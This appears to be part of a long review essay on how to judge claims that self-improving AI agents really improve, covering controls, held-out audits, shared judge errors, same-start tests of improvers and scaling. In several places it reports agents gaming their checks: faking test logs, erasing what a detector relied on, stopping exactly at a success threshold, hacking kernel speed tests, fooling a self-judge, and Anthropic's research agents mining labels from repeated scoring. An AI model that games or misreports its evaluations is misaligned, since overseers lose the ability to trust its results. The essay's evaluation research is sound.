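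Experiments on self-improving agents have several rival causes of this kind, and each needs its own control.

| Rival cause | How it could raise the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger underlying model | The team changes models between the first and last tests | Test the old and new models in both harnesses |
| Human choice of tasks and search space | People choose problems that suit the loop, or put hints in its prompts | Have an independent team choose the tasks, and give every method the same hints and editable files |
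| Human repairs during the run | Somebody fixes a crash or redirects the agent | Log every intervention, give the baseline the same help, and repeat the run without any |
| Recalled or downloaded solutions | The answer is in the model's training data or online | Use tasks written after the training data ends, block internet access, and check the logs for copied solutions |

Even a few lines of human instruction can change the outcome. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave a coding agent short statements of values and ran its improvement loop ten times per condition on each of six tasks. One statement favoured openness to change and included an instruction to prefer bold transformations to small adjustments, while another favoured conservation. On a task from ALE-Bench, all ten runs with the openness statement beat all ten with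 the conservation statement.

Across the six tasks, agents with the openness statement did better than agents with no values (*p* < 0.001), and agents with the conservation statement did worse (*p* = 0.003). Irrelevant text of similar length made no detectable difference, so the content of the statements probably mattered. However, the advantage of openness over no values was statistically significant in only two of the six tasks individually. Liang and colleagues had enough runs to detect these effects, but a team that runs its loop once could easily credit the loop with a gain that came from the agents' instructions.

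Human direction during an experiment can have a similar effect, as when Karpathy pointed the autoresearch agent to another project for ideas. A fresh run without the suggestion would show how much the agent could find by itself.

Recalled solutions are harder to rule out. The agent's tool for running commands had no internet access, but Zhang and colleagues say that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of the models they used. Memory alone cannot explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because both agents used the same model, but a harness that makes several attempts and picks the best may more often recover a fix that the model has already seen. This objection applies less to the gains on Polyglot, because its tasks are less likely to be in the training data.

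## Did the agent improve beyond the tests that guided it?

A loop can produce a real gain that exists only on the tasks that guided it. The toy firm's final agent repaired 62 of the 100 development programs but only 57 of the 100 held-out ones. Suppose the firm retests the agent on the development programs with new seeds and it averages 60 repairs. Then two of the five repairs separating the original scores were due to luck in the winning run. The agent reliably makes the other three, but only because the loop kept changes that happened to suit those 100 programs. The firm cannot detect this by running more seeds on the same programs, so it needs to test the agent on new ones.

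### How a set of tasks wears out

An improvement loop reuses the same tasks in every round, and its later proposals depend on earlier scores. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can raise the development score more than general ability. The improver may write details of particular tasks into the harness, the loop may keep lucky candidates, and the harness may accumulate complicated additions that help only on those tasks. As general improvements run out, such changes will make up a growing share of those that still raise the score.

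Chen and colleagues give an example in ECG-RSI, a system that learns to interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Over three rounds, its error rate on the data that guided it fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Diminishing returns may explain part of the shrinking gains, but performance on three of the seven got worse in the last round.

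Held-out tasks also lose their value as a test if researchers use them to make choices. If the toy firm runs five loops and publishes the agent with the best held-out score, the held-out programs have helped select that agent, so its score is no longer an independent check. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, 54 (60%) reported results on tasks they had not used for any selection. Another 14 also used their evaluation tasks to select something, such as which version to report. The figure of 54 may be too high, because human coders found such separation in only 45% of a random sample.

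### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

In theory, reusing a test can make its scores badly misleading. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject can submit 400 sets of answers and see the score of each. If they guess at random and keep the best set, it will score about 55%. If they instead flip every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 400 sets on each question, the combined answers will score about 69%. They would still get only about half of any new questions right.

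Worst-case theory has to account for people who use scores in this way, so it often predicts more overfitting than occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found less overfitting than the theory predicts on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and in machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle.

There are several likely reasons. Researchers usually propose a change because they expect it to help with the task in general, not because it would change the answers to particular questions. If they learn only whether the total score rose, they learn very little about individual questions from each attempt. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so accidentally suiting a few of them barely changes a method's score.

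Self-improving agents have less of this protection. Many improvers read a full record of each failed task, which reveals far more than a total score, and they can write what they learn directly into the harness. Their test sets are also small. With 60 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the choice of tasks alone gives the score a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for 50,000 images. The ImageNet experience is therefore a reason not to assume that a loop's gains are limited to the tests that guided it, but it can't replace an audit.

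Whether an agent improves beyond the tests that guided it also depends on how the improver works. In *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), four models each made three successive attempts at 120 research tasks. The models that scored lower explored fewer alternatives, relied more on tuning to the development set, and more often accepted gains smaller than the standard error. A better improver may therefore overfit less, although it may also be better at finding flaws in a test.

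Loops can also restrict which changes they keep. In RRSI, the language model that proposes changes also acts as a critic, rejecting any change that contains task names, answers or other details of the development benchmark before it is tested. The loop allows fewer edits per proposal as the run goes on, requires a larger gain from changes that use more tokens, and marks unproductive parts of the harness for deletion. Xia and colleagues compared this with a loop that lacked these restrictions. According to Chen and colleagues, the unrestricted loop reached the highest development score of any version, 92.8, but averaged 40.3 on outside benchmarks, within a point of the starting harness.

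### How much of the gain carries over

The most informative experiments report development and audit results for the same agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, before proposing a change. The developers tested it against the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which learns from one failed attempt at a time. Both loops used 60 Polyglot tasks, and the developers then tested the finished harnesses on two other coding benchmarks.

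Meta-Harness searches for better harness code using a record of earlier candidates and their attempts. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in five fields, using two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They used separate tasks for guiding the loop and for the final test.

| System and setting | Gain on development tasks, in points | Gain on other tasks, in points |
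|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine, coding | 42.4 (from 50.8% to 93.2%) | 10.0 on SWE-bench Pro, 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, coding | 27.1 | −3.4 on SWE-bench Pro, 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual |
| RRSI, coding | 6.0 | 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified |
| RRSI, legal work | 1.1 | 2.3 on new tasks from the same benchmark, at least 3.5 on each of three other office-work benchmarks |
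| RRSI, engineering design | 4.9 | 4.3 on another engineering benchmark |
| Meta-Harness with Qwen, average of five fields | 6.1 | 2.3 on new tasks in the same fields |
| Meta-Harness with GLM, average of five fields | 6.8 | 6.6 on new tasks in the same fields |

The Mendel Gödel Machine kept only about a quarter of its gain on the other benchmarks, but the rest was not necessarily overfitting, because those benchmarks have different kinds of tasks. SWE-bench Pro is also much harder. The starting agent solved 16.7% of its tasks, compared with 50.8% on Polyglot. A better check is to use new tasks from the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues put a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, into the harness developed on Polyglot and ran all 225 Polyglot tasks. It solved all but seven (96.9%). Even if all seven failures were among the 165 tasks that the loop had not used, the agent solved about 96% of those.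 The stronger model accounts for some of this score, but the harness clearly works on more than the original 60 tasks.

The gains outside Polyglot are also uncertain because the tests were small. Judging by the published percentages, each benchmark appears to have had 60 tasks, so the gain of 10 points is six tasks and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's loss of 3.4 points is two. If we treat the before and after tests as independent, the Mendel Gödel Machine's two gains are each about 1.4 standard errors, and their average is about two standard errors. This is moderate evidence of improvement outside Polyglot, but it comes from a single harness.

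Liu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a harness that they had developed with Qwen on 60 SWE-bench tasks. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on those tasks from 45% to 75%. This is good evidence that the changes aren't specific to Qwen. But the same tasks had guided the loop, so the result doesn't show whether the changes help on other tasks.

Meta-Harness improved the held-out score in nine of ten combinations of model and field, including a 14-point gain with GLM on knowledge work. The exception was Qwen on the same kind of work, where the score rose from 51.7% to 58.3% on the tasks that guided Meta-Harness but fell from 40% to 36% on the held-out ones. That is four more successes out of 60 and two fewer out of 50, so the fall could easily be chance. Citing only the Qwen result would be selective, just as reporting only a loop's best result is.

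Gains often carry over, though usually not in full. AIDE²'s improvements on four outside benchmarks are further evidence of this. In legal work, RRSI's gains were larger outside the development set than on it, which is rare.

Nobody yet knows how common these failures are. Chen and colleagues could compare development and audit results in only 26 of the 90 studies in their survey. In 22 of those, some development gain shrank, reversed or failed to appear in the audit. That proportion is probably not typical, because researchers have more reason to discuss the two scores when they disagree, and some of the cases involved a rival method or a rejected candidate.

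### When the audit shares the judge's errors

Results on new tasks can still overstate an agent's improvement if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the loop. For example, a company may use the same language model to score its agent's essays during development and to score essays on new topics afterward. If the model gives higher scores to confident writing, the loop can make the agent more confident without making it more accurate, and this will look like progress in the audit.

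Chen and colleagues express the problem in a formula. Let *b* be the number of points by which the development judge overrates a system on average, and let λ be the share of that bias that the audit grader has too. If the audit has no other systematic error, then

expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × (*b* of the final system − *b* of the starting system)

Suppose the development judge overrates the starting agent by 2 points and the final agent by 12, while the agent's true performance rises by 3. The development score will rise by 13 points. With λ = 0.6, the audited score will rise by 9 points, of which 6 are false. Testing on a million new topics would make that figure more precise but would not remove the 6 false points. A constant bias cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, but a bias that grows during the loop inflates the measured improvement. A loop that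 selects for high scores tends to increase this bias.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such a case. A small version of the model Qwen3 answered grade-school mathematics problems, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training rewarded it for answers it had accepted. A hidden check compared the final answers with the correct ones but was not used in training. Over three seeds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The model had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept. Surface tricks such as padding don't explain this, because the accepted wrong answers had become shorter on average and their errors were in the arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate barely changed, so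 the false gain came from the judge, not the training method.

Judges from other companies shared many of the errors, so a grader from a different company is not necessarily independent. Zhou's figures for one seed imply that an audit using Google's Gemma would have shown a gain of about 12 points, and one using Meta's Llama a gain of about 5, although accuracy had not risen. That makes λ in the formula roughly 0.6 for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama. A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers in that run, and an average of 65% across three runs.

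Zhou designed the experiment to expose this weakness. The model had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for it to disguise. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason step by step, about 84% of its answers were correct before training, and the gap was only 0.09. On a test of factual questions, where the model started at 89% accuracy, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

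Changing the judge's procedure also removed most of the problem. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers even when instructed to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This works for problems with a single correct answer that the judge can usually find, but it would be much harder to apply to an essay or a research plan.

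Most studies of self-improvement avoid the worst of this problem by using tasks with checkable results, such as programs that either pass their tests or fail. Chen and colleagues put 65 of the 90 studies in this group, and the audits in those studies mostly relied on such checks. The other 25 involved at least some open-ended work. Only one of them used human raters alone for its audit, 15 mixed several kinds of grader, four used only a model judge, and five had no audit. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the panel that scored mathematical proofs included a grader that had developed alongside the agent. The agent beat a human-engineered rival when that grader was on the panel, but the two scored about the same without it, at 4.03 and 4.08.

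Checkable results can also share errors. If neither the development set nor the audit tests memory use, a loop can make its agent's programs waste more memory without lowering either score.

### When the loop finds a flaw in the test

Reward hacking makes this problem worse because the loop searches for ways to raise the score. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep a change that exploits a faulty test, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

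In Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, some agents wrote logs that made it look as if they had run tests when they hadn't. The researchers then asked the system to fix this behaviour and scored each new agent with a program that searched its logs for faked tool use. One agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the information the program relied on. Only a person reading the code and logs could tell. This was a separate experiment, so it doesn't undermine the coding gains, but it shows why a rising safety score also needs an audit.

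Chen and colleagues describe a robot-learning loop with stricter checks, including trials in new scenes and a held-out task. The loop accepted a series of changes over 123 rounds, but the robot never completed its target task. One check counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a certain distance of the object, and the agent had learned to stop exactly at that distance.

AIDE² provides evidence in the other direction. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics chip. While working, each agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the finished kernels into the training code of three models and measured how much of the speed-up remained. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training code, they classed 55% of the starting agent's results as reward hacking, compared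 with 39% for the agent at step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The loop had never used tasks of this kind or rewarded honest behaviour.

These percentages correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations. If the combinations were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about two standard errors. But the same kernel can appear in more than one combination, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Weco's human-engineered agent failed the test on 39%, only three combinations more than the final agent, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in failures is a counterexample to the idea that selecting for scores must increase reward hacking. But nearly a third of the final agent's results still failed the test, so a forecaster who counted every isolated speed-up as progress would overestimate what the agent had achieved.

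Designing a test without such flaws is difficult. RSI-Forge uses several AI agents, one of which reviews the others' work, to turn published papers into research tasks with automatic grading. The evaluator loads the hidden test data into memory and deletes the file before it runs a submitted program, and another model checks each submission for rule-breaking. Wang and colleagues found that agents could still reach other grading materials in some tasks. Of the records of repairs made while building the tasks, 37% mentioned a way to gain points without doing the intended work. Human experts also rated the finished tasks as easier to cheat on than AI judges did.

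## Did the system get better at improving itself?

An audit with new tasks and a sound grader can show that the final agent is better than the first one, but neither it nor a series of audits along the way can show that the improver got better. In most self-improving systems the agent and its improver change together, so the improver from round 10 only works on the agent from round 10. If that round brings a large gain, the improver may have become more skilful, or the agent may have reached a state from which any improver would have done well. Allowing the system to rewrite its improver doesn't show that the improver got better either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that an editable improver is not necessarily an effective one.

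A score curve can mislead readers about whether a system is getting better at improving itself, because its shape also depends on how easy the starting agent is to improve. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a coding agent that rewrites its own code without using benchmark scores to choose the changes. In one run, its score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 60.0% to 81.7% with the first accepted change, then by only 5.0 points over the next four. The first gain was large because the starting agent was easy to improve, not because ELITE was better at improving itself at that point. ELITE had first written seven separate changes to that agent, and six of them raised the score to between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own. With another starting agent and another model, the first accepted change gained one task out of 60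 and the next two gained four, so the same method seemed to be speeding up.

### Why more runs don't help

Chen, Zhu and Zheng reduce the problem to two agents, A and B. Both score zero, but any improver raises A's score by 0.1 on average and B's by 0.8. For example, A may be unable to solve the tasks, while B solves most of them but writes its answers in the wrong format, as the first agent in *Hyperagents* did. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one seems better by 0.7, although both would do equally well on the same agent. Choosing starting agents with equal scores doesn't prevent this, because A and B already have equal scores.

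The table compares this explanation with a rival one, in which the starting agent makes no difference and the later improver really is better.

| Improver and starting agent | Does an ordinary run include it? | Gain if only the starting agent matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver, agent A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Earlier improver, agent B | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
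| Later improver, agent A | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Later improver, agent B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two explanations differ only in the rows that an ordinary run leaves out.

To state this generally, let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the expected audited gain when improver *I* works on system *s* with a fixed budget. A later improver *I*′ is better than an earlier improver *I* at *s* if

*g*(*s*, *I*′) > *g*(*s*, *I*)

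Chen and colleagues assume that the state of the system determines the improver, so that *I* = φ(*s*) for some function φ. The "state" here includes any part of the run's history that affects the improver. An ordinary run then gives information only about *g*(*s*, φ(*s*)), the gain from one improver per state. The data would be the same if every improver gained exactly *g*(*s*, φ(*s*)) from state *s*, so that the choice of improver had no effect. This holds however many runs the researchers do and wherever they start them. More runs make the estimates of *g*(*s*, φ(*s*)) more precise, but they don't show what a different improver would gain from the same state.

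The assumption is strong, and real loops can violate it. Random choices may leave two runs with the same agent but different improvers, and comparing how those runs continue would be informative. But Chen and colleagues note that loops nearly satisfy the assumption if they change their improver only through their own accepted edits.

### The same-start test

The solution is to run the missing combinations on purpose. The toy firm, whose loop can rewrite the improver's instructions, would do it like this:

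1. Save the original improver, and save the rewritten one after, say, ten rounds.
2. Choose one or more starting agents before seeing any results. Both improvers get identical copies, including any notes or memory.
3. Give both improvers the same budget for proposing and testing changes.
4. Run each improver several times from each starting agent.
5. Audit the agents that they produce.
6. Compare the averages, and report the uncertainty in the difference.

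An improver that does better than its predecessor with one starting agent may not do better with another. If it has learned to fix answer formats, it will do well with agent B but no better than before with agent A. The firm should therefore say whether its result is for one starting agent or an average over several.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues rejected a comparison in SwarmRSI, a system of cooperating research agents, because the later arm started with parts of earlier solutions. They also rejected the transfer test in *Hyperagents* because, by their reading, each improver was transferred with its own task agent. If so, a better starting point may explain some of the transferred improvers' large lead over the original.

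Comparing an evolving improver with a fixed one, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation, doesn't test whether the system got better at improving itself. After the first few rounds, the two loops are working on different agents, so the improvers are no longer starting from the same point.

A loop that rewrites its improver can beat a fixed improver without ever producing a better one. Suppose the loop only switches between two equally good sets of instructions. Each set leads to different ideas, so the loop will find more improvements than one that keeps a single set until its ideas run out. In a same-start test, the two sets would tie. A loop can also produce a better improver but use so much of its budget on rewriting that the fixed improver finishes ahead.

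### The Self-Taught Optimizer: better improvers, but only with GPT-4

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, includes a same-start test. Zelikman and colleagues scored each version of the improver by giving it the same simple program for the parity puzzle and measuring the accuracy of the program it returned. STOP's rising curve is therefore an exception, because each point is the score of a different improver on the same problem.

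With GPT-4, the original improver scored about 61%, which left room for easy gains. A hand-written improver that kept building on its best solution scored 64.2% over ten runs.

Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, on five new tasks. The table shows the scores of the starting program and of the programs the two improvers made from it.

| Task | Starting program | After the original improver | After the improved improver |
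|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The parity puzzle without mislabeled examples | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

These tasks were not used to choose the improver, so the large gains on four of the five are good evidence that it was better. But this was a single improver, picked because it had done well. The table shows that GPT-4 can write a better improver, but the only evidence of how often it does comes from the five runs on the parity puzzle.

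Average performance fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model, as it had with GPT-3.5. Some of GPT-3.5's failures came from ideas that were harmless for puzzle programs but not for the improver. One was to replace random bits of text in a program, line by line, which does less damage to a short puzzle program than to the longer improver. GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4 at improving the improver, even though it had scored higher at improving puzzle programs with the original improver (65% compared with 61%).

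This is also the main limit of STOP's test, which measures how well an improver works on puzzle programs. Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver can get better at improving those programs without getting better at rewriting itself.

### AIDE²: a tie that is hard to interpret

The ignition test in AIDE² measured how well improvers worked on research agents, which is closer to what forecasters care about. Srikanth and colleagues started six loop runs of 50 steps each from the agent that the main run had accepted at step 47. That agent was the improver in three runs, and Weco's human-engineered agent was the improver in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered one.

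The discovered agent's runs reached their final level sooner on average, after about 20 steps compared with about 40. If this difference is real, it could halve the cost of every later round. But early plateaus are common by chance. In a null loop with 50 proposals, the best score appears by step 20 about 41% of the time (21/51). Each arm had only three runs, so Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and conclude only that the discovered agent was not obviously worse as an improver.

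The final grades may also be a poor measure of the improvers. The loops used these private grades to select agents, which inflates them, and nobody audited the six final agents on outside benchmarks. The main run had also ended close to these grades, at 0.778. If agents can't score much above 0.78 on these tasks, a good improver and a mediocre one will both end near that score.

Even a clear tie would not show that the loop had made its own agents better improvers, because the human-engineered agent is not an earlier version of the discovered one. The comparison can help decide whether the loop could replace the improver that people built for it. To find out whether the loop's own agents had become better improvers, Weco would also have to use the original starting agent as the improver. If those runs ended far below 0.78, the loop would have raised a weak improver to about the level of one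 that took engineers two years to build.

### MetaRSI: a clear gain with unclear error bars

The most favourable result comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its system, MetaRSI, can improve an agent by creating training data, editing the harness or training the model. A scheduler decides which of these to do next and can rewrite the instructions for each. After a complete round, called a term, another agent reads the record of what worked and revises the scheduler's instructions. The same small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays all of these roles.

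The first term raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 40.0 to 50.9. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system and gave each another term with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the updated improver added 7.2 to the other. The updated improver did better on all four benchmarks, with margins ranging from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.3 points on AIME mathematics problems.

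The scores are averages over five seeds, but the main text gives no standard error for the 2.3-point difference. It can be roughly estimated from the benchmark sizes (89, 731, 100 and 60 tasks). If the model is about as inconsistent from one attempt to the next as the web-browsing agent on WebArena, that inconsistency alone would give the difference a standard error of about 0.85 points, and the updated improver's lead would be 2.7 standard errors. But the loop also varies from run to run. If that adds a standard deviation of 2 points to each run's score, the lead falls to 1.5 standard errors. The result is promising, but readers would need the actual standard error to judge how strong it is.

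The better improver may also have an advantage only on this particular system, because it had learned from a term spent on the same model and the same kinds of task. A test from a different starting system, such as another model, would show whether it had become better at improvement in general.

Chen and colleagues found a few other tests in which both improvers started from the same point with matched budgets, and the later improver did better in these too. In Sivia, a system that learns to draw, the original and learned updaters revised the same skill. MASS compared how well two generations of a model designed workflows for other agents. Its gains should be treated with caution because they were graded by model judges, and one of the two outside judges had also written the practice tasks. MASS showed no improvement on two benchmarks with executable tests.

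### What compounding would need

One successful same-start test shows that an improver got better once. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the test with several successive improvers and find that the gain from each one to the next keeps growing. Chen and colleagues add that researchers should say how many rounds the claim covers and count all the resources used.

Tan and colleagues come closest to providing such evidence. They write that "Compounding is the headline" of a longer, five-term experiment. After the shared first term, one path kept the original improver while the other updated its improver after every term. The table gives the gains in points, with the middle row calculated from the published totals.

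| | Original improver | Updated improvers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| Terms 3 to 5, average per term | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total, including the shared first term | 20.7 | 26.2 | 5.5 |

The updated improvers' advantage per term shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7. In relative terms it grew, with their gain rising from about one and a half times the original improver's to twice as much. The gap between the totals widened in every term, but it would have done so even if the advantage per term had been constant.

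Neither trend answers the question, because the improvers being compared started from the same system only in term 2. From term 3 onward, the updated improvers worked on a better system, which probably had less left to improve, so the table may understate how good they had become. Tan and colleagues could test this by giving the improvers from all five terms the same starting system.

They also describe the gains of six frontier models as compounding. Each model improved its own harness over three terms, and the average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 80.0% to 91.3%, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The gains shrank partly because scores were nearing 100%, but the share of remaining failures removed also fell, from 37% in the first term to 22% in the second and 12% in the third. The failures that survive are presumably harder to fix, so the improvers may not have got worse. Still,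 the gains accumulated with diminishing returns, and the experiment had no second improver for comparison.

RSIFlow, whose improver evolves, has a more suitable design. According to Chen and colleagues, its developers applied the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial agent, and the later ones did better. But the paper does not state that the improvers had equal budgets.

Growth in an advantage is also much harder to measure than the advantage itself. Let *G*₀, *G*₁ and *G*₂ be the average gains of three successive improvers from the same start. The growth in the advantage is

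(*G*₂ − *G*₁) − (*G*₁ − *G*₀) = *G*₂ − 2*G*₁ + *G*₀

If the three averages are independent and each has variance *v*, a single advantage such as *G*₁ − *G*₀ has variance 2*v*, but the growth has variance 6*v*. Researchers therefore need three times as many runs per improver to measure the growth as precisely as a single advantage.

The cost of producing each new improver also matters. MetaRSI's two copies had equal budgets in term 2, but Tan and colleagues count the cost of updating the improver separately. By their totals, the original improver gained roughly another 3 points in term 3. If the update had cost as much as a full term, the same money could have let the original improver run term 3 as well and gain almost 8 points in total, more than the updated improver's 7.2. The update probably cost far less, since it only revises instructions, and later terms can reuse it. But if each new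 improver costs more to find than the last, the advantage can keep growing while the gain per dollar falls.

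## Do results from small experiments hold at the scale of frontier AI development?

A same-start test can show that one improver is better than another, but researchers have so far run such tests only on problems that cost very little compared with developing a frontier model. The results may not hold at frontier scale for three reasons. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one. An agent that can raise a numeric score may not be able to do research that can't be scored automatically. And speeding up one task may add little to a company's overall output.

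### From small models to large ones

Researchers have measured the gains from new optimizers at several model sizes and found that they can shrink as models grow. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on one with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the advantage no longer improved benchmark scores. The model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks, and the one trained with Muon, one of the fastest rivals, 67.0%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

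The decline may come from the optimizers' settings rather than the optimizers. A full search for good settings takes too much computation on large models, so Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked this prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out how each optimizer's settings should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared with the wrong rules. Small mistakes in the settings matter because a model's prediction error falls very slowly as computation increases. By Qiu and colleagues' figures, settings that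 leave the error 1% too high can have the same effect as losing about 20% of the computation.

Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, but developers have used Muon to train models with a trillion. Its inventors developed it for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. An idea from a very small experiment can therefore reach the frontier, although its adoption doesn't show how much of the speed-up remains at that scale.

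Some gains grow with scale. According to one estimate, the training methods of 2023 needed about 22,000 times less computation than those of 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this improvement by removing innovations from small language models. Most of the innovations made training less than twice as efficient, and together they made it less than ten times as efficient.

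The missing improvement seems to come mainly from changes that matter more in larger training runs. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy performance target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, which is far below that of the largest training runs, and estimated a total improvement of about 3,360 times. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale.

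The total is uncertain because the experimental models had at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in a trend becomes large when the trend is extended to frontier scale. The conclusion that the two changes account for most of the improvement is more robust, since it held when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends 25% larger or smaller.

An improvement loop that tests every idea only on a small model can reject the ideas that would help most at large scale. Suppose a new design is 0.9 times as efficient as the old one in a small run, but its relative efficiency rises by 30% with each tenfold increase in computation. In a run with 100,000 times the computation, it would be about 3.3 times as efficient (0.9 × 1.3⁵). The loop would reject this design, and might accept a change that is 5% better in the small run but doesn't help at scale.

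### Anthropic's automated researchers

One of the most impressive results on a small research problem comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model well using only labels from a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

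The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy of the strong model trained without correct labels − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model trained with correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

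Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. People had given each agent a different, loosely defined research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made slower progress.

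The people's work and the agents' work may have cost about the same. At $150 an hour, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, not counting computing. But the people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. A fairer test would have given the people the same freedom and a coding agent.

The score of 0.97 is also a development score, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see the result each time. Some exploited this by training models with many random seeds, keeping the luckiest one and using it to train the next. They also changed single answers to learn the correct labels from the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

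The researchers also tested two of the agents' methods from the chat task on checking mathematical answers and computer programs. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programs. It relied on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for programs. This is good evidence that at least one of the agents' ideas works beyond the original data, although the evidence still comes from the same small models.

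The test at production scale was less successful. It used a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, not the one that had scored 0.97. This method estimates when the weak model's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's preferences. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's preferences on the production data were too weak for the method to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they had not elicited those preferences properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

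One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence that the agents' discoveries cannot scale. Still, the only success here was on small models. It should raise a forecaster's estimate of how well agents search for methods more than their estimate of how much those methods would improve a frontier model.

### From numeric scores to open-ended research

The agents at Anthropic could quickly measure every idea with a numerical score. In much research, nobody can tell that quickly whether an idea is working, and researchers also have to decide what to measure.

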